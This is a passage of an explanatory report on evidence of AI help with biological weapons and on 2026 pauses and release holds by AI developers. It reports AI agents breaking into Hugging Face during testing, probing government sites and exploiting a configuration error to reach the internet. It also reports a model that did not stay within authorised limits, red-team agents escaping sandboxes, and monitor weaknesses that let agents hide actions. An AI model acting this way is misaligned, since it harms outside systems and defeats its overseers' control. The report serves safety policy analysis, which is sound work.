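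Models also do worse when they have to decide what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%. Results with one-sentence hints suggested that the agents had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. The test is small and comes from a startup, Gamow Labs. Its criteria are based on what a laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

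### Planning studies

In a planning study, participants write plans for a biological attack and specialists grade them. RAND, an American think tank, and OpenAI published such studies in early 2024. RAND's 36 participants did about as well with the internet alone as with the internet and a chatbot, and the plans written with AI still had major flaws. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

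Safeguards may explain part of the difference. RAND's participants used public models and struggled with refusals, while OpenAI used a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. Both studies tested models far weaker than current ones, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic's more recent planning trials found larger effects. Biologists with doctorates scored almost twice as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Mythos Preview, they earned 64% of the available marks with the model and 37% without it. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

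Anthropic ran these trials on its own models, and a plan that impresses a grader can still fail in the laboratory. But they are still the best public evidence on how much AI helps trained people, because nobody appears to have published a trial in which experts used AI while doing the physical work.

### The laboratory trial

The strongest evidence on beginners comes from a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' biological safety filters off.

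The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitated making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions, so participants had to work out which supplies and steps they needed. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

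Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of three core tasks as the main measure. Four people in the AI group completed all three, compared with five in the internet group.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same task, among people who attended almost every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |
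| Researchers' assumption for all three tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% |

The AI group did better on some other measures. It finished the easiest core task about six days sooner on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. These 21 results are not independent, since someone who gets further in a task passes several steps in a row. But the pattern makes it fairly likely that AI helped people make progress, even though it did not help more of them finish.

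The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which had a representative on the advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, according to the researchers, who also registered their main measure in advance. That would have made it hard to switch to a more convenient one later.

### What the numbers rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main comparison is very uncertain. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded and one fewer in the internet group, the AI group would have had the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues estimated that the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true ratio were at the upper end of that interval, AI would raise the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 17%.

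The trial was too small because the researchers had planned for much higher success rates than they observed. They calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, so a null result is weak evidence that AI gave no help.

To get more out of the data, they pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimates that AI made a beginner about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range and about an 86% chance that AI helped at all. (The main result's interval also ends at 2.62, but that is a coincidence.)

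Suppose 20% of beginners could do a task with the internet alone. The estimate implies that about 28% could do it with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models made beginners five or ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but it does not rule out a doubling, no effect or a small reduction in success.

The trial showed no sign that a modest gain on each task grows over a long project, though in principle it could. If three tasks were independent and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. In the same statistical model, the ratio for the three core tasks was only 1.32.

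In the question tests, Zhang and colleagues gave beginners models of roughly the same generation and found that accuracy rose fourfold. In the laboratory, the best estimate of the gain is about 40%, and there may be no gain at all. Anyone who used the question tests to predict laboratory uplift would have greatly overestimated it for the models of 2025.

### Why AI did not help more

The participants used the models heavily, sending an average of 23 messages a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do delicate work teaches more than reading about it. People who used AI more were no more likely to finish the easiest core task.

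The models often gave bad advice, and a beginner would struggle to recognise it. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would quickly produce answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (SecureBio and RAND, November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked for such mistakes in the AI group's transcripts and notebooks, concentrating on one core task. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right materials and approach, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

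But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people began the physical work with a plan that could have succeeded. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded, and the other 17 failed in the laboratory. Another 31 people had faulty plans that ruled out success before the physical work began.

So hands-on skill was still a barrier, but a smaller one than it first appeared. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at the physical work.

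### Newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from a new trial, but it doesn't measure that uplift, because the new models were not helping anyone in a laboratory.

By early December 2026, no research group appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The nearest substitute is a set of forecasts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the trial's results were known. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters, who predicted 16%, were the most accurate, and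 virologists, who predicted 40%, were the least.

Most of the forecasters took a second survey after learning the results. Their median forecast was that 7% of participants given AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They may have overcorrected. They had not seen the later analysis of the models' mistakes, and Parry and colleagues acknowledge that AI has tended to improve on question-based tests faster than forecasters expected.

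By a standard calculation, a repeat would also need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

In METR's account of the trial, a researcher who helped to run it says money was not the main obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology question tests. But it took the full attention of four people for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models during it. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. At that pace, developers will always have replaced the models tested by the time the best evidence is published.

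METR suggests running trials about twice a year, and new money may help. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026 with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes the lab as the first of its kind. One of its aims is to make sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

### How developers rate the danger

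Developers have taken precautions without waiting for trials to find uplift. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability, meaning that it might give real help to a person with basic training who wanted to create a known threat. OpenAI called the rating a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this. The laboratory trial, which was under way at the time, later gave some support to OpenAI's doubts. Its results do not show that the rating was a mistake, because a developer that cannot rule out a catastrophe has reason to add safeguards before the evidence is definitive.

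Anthropic uses two capability thresholds, which correspond roughly to the two kinds of uplift described earlier. CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

Anthropic said in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model could save a well-funded team a lot of work without enabling it to develop a new kind of weapon.

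The statement about Mythos 5 is much stronger than anything the public trials of beginners support. The trials do not contradict it, because it is about different people and a much newer model, but outsiders cannot check it either. An outside group, SecureBio, did review the full chemical and biological section of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February about an earlier model, in what it called the first review of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

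### The dispute over skill and materials

People disagree about whether the 2025 trial is reassuring. They mostly accept the same numbers but have different views about what usually stops an attacker.

Olvera thinks it is practical skill. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone who already knows how. Students may need more than 50 attempts to master even routine measuring of liquids. Much of what an experienced biologist knows is tacit knowledge, the feel and judgement that nobody has written down, so a model trained on text has had little chance to learn it.

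Evidence from ordinary science fits this view. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. If AI does not much speed up experiments by trained people with good equipment and honest aims, it is unlikely to transform those of an amateur working in secret.

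In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak reply that “tacit knowledge” covers very different abilities. They think a beginner can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so many people have the basic skills. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to harm may not require it.

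The trial gives some support to both. More than half the internet group completed the easiest core task in eight weeks without a teacher or AI, which surprised the researchers. A lack of basic skill was therefore a weaker barrier than many people had assumed. But only one in fifteen completed all three core tasks, so the need to carry out a long sequence of work was a stronger barrier.

AI could also make poor judgement less of a barrier by helping people work out why an experiment failed, a skill the Virology Capabilities Test measures. But models still choose the next experiment poorly in Reilly and colleagues' test, which doesn't give them the right question to answer.

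Critics also say the trial tested the wrong people. Trained biologists can recognise bad advice and ask better questions, and they need less help. Anthropic's planning trials suggest that they do gain from recent models. METR considers laboratory trials with experts essential but much harder to run, partly because success in new research is hard to define and partly because the work needs closer oversight. Until someone runs one, the claim that AI gives experts dangerous help rests on planning exercises and developers' statements.

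The trial could not test how hard it is to obtain materials and equipment, which is another barrier. The researchers supplied everything, whereas an attacker would have to buy or steal it without attracting attention. The success rates of 5% to 7% therefore overstate what a beginner could do alone. However, a determined attacker could study at home, ask others for help and continue beyond eight weeks, which participants could not do.

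Some materials are already becoming harder to get. In late 2026 the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The June letter to Congress had asked for compulsory checks on such orders.

Intent may matter more than any of these. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research which found that militants of the Nigerian group Boko Haram had used several chatbots for propaganda, combat operations and the design of explosive devices. This is good evidence that violent groups will use AI, but the weapons were conventional. A group that can already kill people with explosives has little reason to attempt a long biological project that would probably fail.

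A state laboratory has more patience and better staff. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons, and some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories. Laboratories that study pathogens also have legitimate reasons to ask about them, so the blocked requests are at most weak evidence of weapons work. Enikos' Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis also quotes Drew Endy, a Stanford University biologist, who considers the effect of present chatbots on biological risk relatively limited.

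Endy is more worried about models trained directly on biological data. In August 2026 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute announced that such models had designed complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that infect bacteria. Abilities like this could eventually help experts make something new. These models can be quite small, so a pause that applied only to training runs above a high computing threshold would probably miss them.

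### Biology compared with hacking

The case for a pause looks very different depending on which of the two dangers it rests on.

| | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attacks on record | Many, on companies and governments | None publicly known |
| Best evidence of uplift | Attacks that became faster and more frequent | One large laboratory trial, with 2025 models |
| Recovery | Usually possible within days or weeks | Impossible for those who die; an epidemic can spread far beyond its target |

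The evidence on hacking is much better than the evidence on biological weapons. Investigators can study real attacks, and defenders can repair a flaw after the first victim reports it. Attacks on hospitals or power supplies could kill people, but so far the damage has been mostly limited and reversible.

In biology, the evidence is thin and the worst outcomes are far more severe. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among those who took both surveys, the median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. A 0.2% chance of $1 trillion in damage in a year is an expected cost of $2 billion for that year, which would justify a good deal of precaution.

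The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of an AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of an internet group. Given that result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They evidently expected a fivefold difference in completion rates to only about double the risk, which makes sense if a lack of materials or intent also limits attacks.

These figures are informed guesses about an event with almost no precedent. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Opinions outside the survey also differ widely. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that a bioweapon incident affecting a whole society was possible within the next year, while Endy sees little effect from today's chatbots.

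The potential severity of a biological attack is a good reason to act on weaker evidence than we would require for hacking. It is reasonable to wait for observed cases to learn about ransomware, but the first AI-assisted epidemic could be the catastrophe itself. However, the same reasoning can justify almost any precaution if nobody has to show that the probability of harm is more than negligible.

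METR's plan for twice-yearly trials depends on the developer being able to undo a release. If a trial shows dangerous uplift, the developer tightens the safeguards, having accepted a somewhat higher risk for a few months. METR says the plan does not work for releases that nobody can reverse. An open-weight model would have to go through the trial before its release, and a trial on the scale of Active Site's would take many months.

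## Pauses and holds tied to test results, and those that happened

A test for a dangerous ability does little good unless a bad result changes what the developer does next. Developers could promise in advance to stop if a test goes badly. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out such a promise for the whole industry, which they called coordinated pausing. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

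### How a failed test would lead to a pause

The scheme has five steps.

1. Developers or outsiders test every frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to develop new biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and postpones any further training runs. The developer does the same with similar models, keeps them from users, and stops publishing related research.
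3. Other developers learn of the result and stop work on models like the one that failed.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, guards it more closely against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume work once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Step 2 rules out fine-tuning, the smaller rounds of training that adjust an existing model, but fine-tuning is also one of the main ways to make a model safer in step 4. Developers would need an exemption for safety work, and somebody would have to decide which work qualifies.

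Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign an agreement with one another to pause. They could also all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed. The auditor could then tell the other developers about the failure. Finally, a law could require both the tests and the pause. A law would be the hardest to ignore but would need the most political support. Agreements among competitors may break antitrust law.

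Under a purely voluntary scheme, nobody could make a developer run the tests, let alone pause. Alaga and Schuett suggest that employees could report a skipped test to a trusted outsider, or that developers could give an auditor the right to read documents and attend meetings.

### What counts as failing

Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold, because stopping work across an industry is drastic, but they don't want it to miss dangerous models. They leave open where to set it and how closely a model must resemble the failed one before its developer has to stop.

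Chance makes any threshold less reliable. Suppose developers agreed that a model fails if it completes a cyber range in at least three of ten attempts. This rule is hypothetical, but AISI has often used ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would pass in 38% of tests, while a model with a true rate of 20% would fail in 32%. More attempts would reduce these errors, and developers could afford them at a few hundred dollars a run on AISI's hardest range.

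A false alarm disrupts more work in a coordinated scheme than under one company's policy because it stops every developer. If five developers each tested four harmless models a year, and each model had a 5% chance of failing by mistake, there would be one false alarm a year on average, and all five developers would have to stop work on similar models.

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett knew of no tests for the ability to exploit software flaws or develop weapons. Cyber ranges have since filled much of the gap for hacking, and developers could now agree to stop if a model took over a hardened network without help. But such an agreement would need results in time to act on them, and AISI published GPT-6 Astra's results on its hardest range in December 2026, about three months after OpenAI began to release the model.

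Biology has no test that would trigger a pause at the right moment. Models were outscoring virologists on questions by early 2025, so a rule based on question tests would have stopped the industry then. But the laboratory trial that summer did not show that the same generation of models helped more beginners finish the core tasks. A rule based on laboratory trials would be closer to the real danger but much slower, since that trial's results took six months to arrive.

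Who does the testing also affects how often a pause would happen. A developer that writes its own tests has a reason to make them easy to pass. Outsiders have less reason to, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model unless a law gives them access. Alaga and Schuett also considered having developers examine one another's models, but they cite a survey that found little support for this.

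The scheme would also have started too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the harm came during the test in step 1, before there was a result to act on. Alaga and Schuett tell developers to isolate a model once they discover it is dangerous, but isolating it before the test would be safer.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

A company can also make this kind of promise alone. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

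On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's main reason was that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if one company stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research.

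Some of the criticism was about whether Anthropic had changed its terms. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejected the idea that the promise had always depended on other companies making similar ones. The commenter wrote that the old policy could have stated that condition directly, but that it read as unconditional. Every voluntary conditional pause has this problem, since outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can rewrite.

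Anthropic's reasoning is fairly strong when the danger is misuse. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, attackers can use that one instead, so a pause by Anthropic protects almost nobody. The reasoning is much weaker for break-ins by a company's own agents, because the company can end those by no longer running the agents, whatever its rivals do.

The condition about a significant lead also makes some sense. If a company is far ahead of its rivals, no one else can offer its best model's abilities, so its pause would keep those abilities from everyone. But Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition may seldom apply.

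In June 2026 Anthropic asked for a collective mechanism instead. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that it wanted developers to be able to slow down or temporarily stop if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. The proposed trigger was self-improvement rather than hacking or biology. Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a pledge "that never has to be kept", because one rival would always refuse.

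### Holds on finished models in 2026

From February to June 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos because it was good at finding software flaws. Amodei later wrote, in a post that Tech Trenches quotes, that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Anthropic kept developing its next models during the hold and had finished Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by June.

Export controls held up those two models for about 18 days. Under coordinated pausing, when one company's model proves dangerous, other companies should also pause similar models. The closest any case came to this was OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers, after officials judged it about as capable as those two. But the restrictions only limited access to finished models, and neither company appears to have published what they cost.

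On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the "Critical" capability threshold for hacking. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI rated the model "Critical" on 1 September and began to release it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities.

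Under coordinated pausing, OpenAI would have kept the whole model from users, and other developers would have stopped work on similar ones. OpenAI instead restricted the dangerous feature and sold the rest. This prevents much of the misuse with far less disruption than a pause would cause, provided the restrictions hold. If people get round them, they can use a model that OpenAI rates as able to attack hardened systems.

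OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September it halted the rollout because its own researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what OpenAI had authorised it to do. OpenAI therefore acted on tests of how the model behaved, whereas most of the proposals above rely on tests of what a model can do.

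Alaga and Schuett also allow for tests of behaviour, which may be the better trigger for a pause when the danger is an agent attacking on its own. OpenAI had publicly released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, by early December, so its customers waited at most about two months for a newer model.

### OpenAI's two stops to training

The attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI's first pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) said the pause lasted two weeks. It applied to reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI meant to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

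OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers six days later, so the pause can't have delayed the company's next flagship by much.

OpenAI paused training again in September, for the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. This time it also stopped testing its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. KQED links the decision to agents that had probed government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different trigger, a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

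During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents used previously unknown flaws to escape some of these environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI barred internet access during training. It announced the restart on 23 October.

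OpenAI set the condition for ending this pause and ended it when it judged that the condition had been met. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified those fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

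The stop also helped people outside the company. OpenAI's tests uncovered a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and its maintainers released fixed versions. This gives some support to the argument that a pause gives defenders time, though they could look for such flaws without one.

OpenAI later wrote that the September stop had "a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Its rivals do not seem to have joined in. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the first days of OpenAI's stop.

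| Case in 2026 | Trigger | Length | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Skill at finding software flaws | February to June | General release | Work on the next models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | About 18 days | Users' access | The controls concerned access, not training |
| GPT-5.6 | Officials' judgement of its abilities | No public figure known | Full release | Release in restricted tiers |
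| OpenAI's August pause | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | Reinforcement learning for deployment | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" rating for hacking | No end date announced | Public access to its full hacking abilities | Release of the rest of the model |
| OpenAI's September stop | Agents' activity on outside networks | 11 days | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Security repairs and break-out tests |
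| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of its behaviour | A successor was public by early December | Release | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra |

In these cases, worries about a model's abilities or behaviour mostly led to holds on release. OpenAI stopped training twice, both times because of an incident, whereas coordinated pausing is meant to stop training before an incident happens. Both stops were short, so they provide little evidence about a pause of six months or more.

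### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic, which had planned to begin pretraining its next model that month, would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first main stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

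Protecting the weights matters for preventing misuse as well as loss of control. A thief who ran a stolen model on other computers would escape Anthropic's monitoring and access limits. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay also let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work protects Anthropic's models but does not directly protect a hospital with old software.

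Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are so close together, but it is less substantial compared with the growth in hacking ability. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete grows by about 23% in six weeks and 5% in 11 days. Most of the value of such short delays therefore depends on how people use the time.

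Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can check the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. The same post notes that the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, which is a good reason to believe the delay was real. METR, which has been assessing Anthropic's safety practices since October, might also be able to check the dates, but it does not appear to have done so publicly.

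Anthropic's customers probably barely noticed the training delay, because the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Tech Trenches mentions a separate hold on the general release of some newer models until Anthropic improves the filters that detect misuse. The training delay received more press coverage, but the release hold addresses human attackers much more directly.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the news about the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise shows little about what investors thought of the delay.

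Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. The aim is to keep AI from speeding up its own development so much that people can no longer follow it. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

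Older models can still do capability research during those 14 days, so the wait should delay the next model by less than two weeks. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Fine-tuning creates the same difficulty for coordinated pausing. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. That would slow development more, but how much more depends on how useful the new model is compared with the old one.

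The waiting period is one of five parts of his proposed legislation. Developers would also have to assess risks, submit to tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and give evaluators access similar to an employee's. The government could block the training or deployment of a model that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes this as a power to halt development temporarily.

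In June Amodei proposed only a power to block or reverse a release. The November plan extends that power to training, which makes the plan close to the legal version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants the government to be able to impose a pause on an individual developer whose safety work falls behind its models.

Amodei rejects a general pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Such a pause would mostly remove the worry about authoritarian states, so Amodei would have to rely on his other two reasons. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in Amodei's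 essay of why he thinks AI can be built safely.

Amodei argues that whether people can misuse a model for cyber attacks or biological weapons depends on the safeguards its developer adds and how the developer tests them. That is a reason to require tests, and to call a halt if they go badly, but not to stop a developer whose safeguards work. He bases the waiting period on self-improvement instead.

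Mowshowitz supports the tests but doubts they will have consequences. The major laboratories already test their models before release, and he wants to know who would audit the results and what would happen if they were bad. He worries that a company could write one document to satisfy the law and keep another as its real policy, and says Anthropic has already done this under a California law. He also thinks the evaluators inside laboratories have not received the full access the companies promised.

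Democratic congressman Greg Casar wants more than pacing. He responded to the essay by promoting a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

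They want to measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a text has N words and the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the words that came next, its perplexity is (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)) raised to the power 1/N. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. A lower perplexity means better predictions, and OpenAI calls the measure its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

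Perplexity would be a poor trigger for a pause meant to prevent misuse. It measures how well a model predicts text in general, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in hacking ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Agents carrying out long attacks depend on that kind of reasoning. Altman and Brockman want to combine perplexity with other tests, which could include tests of hacking or biology.

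For the first threshold, they want developers to show that people can still monitor what their models are doing. Altman wrote in a post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that monitoring and alignment would be the immediate limits on progress. Monitoring addresses the risk from agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. It does less to stop a person from using a monitored model to cause harm, unless the developer also looks for misuse and acts on what it finds.

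The two essays differ most in who would enforce the limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan as an agreement among laboratories, while Amodei wants a law. Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman give governments no specific role and do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Alaga and Schuett's scheme also left its thresholds open, but it listed ways to monitor and enforce them.

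OpenAI's essay bases its case for limits on keeping people in control, not on biological weapons or cyber attacks. Altman and Brockman mention cyber threats only as something AI helps defend against, and say shared standards should leave few opportunities for misuse. The essay therefore adds little to the argument for a pause because of misuse.

### Which measure acts on which danger

The table compares the measures by their direct effects. None of the measures recalls a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded or stolen.

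| Measure | Misuse of released models | Break-ins during testing | Abilities not yet trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment hold or restricted tiers | Keeps the model from some or all users while it lasts | No effect | No effect |
| Limits on one dangerous feature, as with GPT-6 Astra | Reduce it, if users can't get round them | No effect when testers switch the limits off | No effect |
| Pause on training new models | No effect on models already on sale | Prevents break-ins by agents in training, but not by finished models | Delays them |
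| Stop to training, testing and internal tool use, as at OpenAI in September | No effect on models already on sale | Prevents them while it lasts | Delays them |
| Industry-wide pause after a failed test | Reduces it, if developers also restrict similar models on sale | Too late for a break-in during the test that the model fails | Delays them, if a weaker model fails first |
| Waiting period before a new model helps to build the next | No effect | Little effect, since tests can continue | Delays them somewhat |
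| Limits on superintelligence | No effect on models below the limit | No effect on models below the limit | Prevent abilities above the limit until it rises |

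## Rivals, open models and the problem of enforcement

A pause binds only the developers who take part in it, so attackers can still use models from other developers. This problem is hardest to solve for open-weight models.

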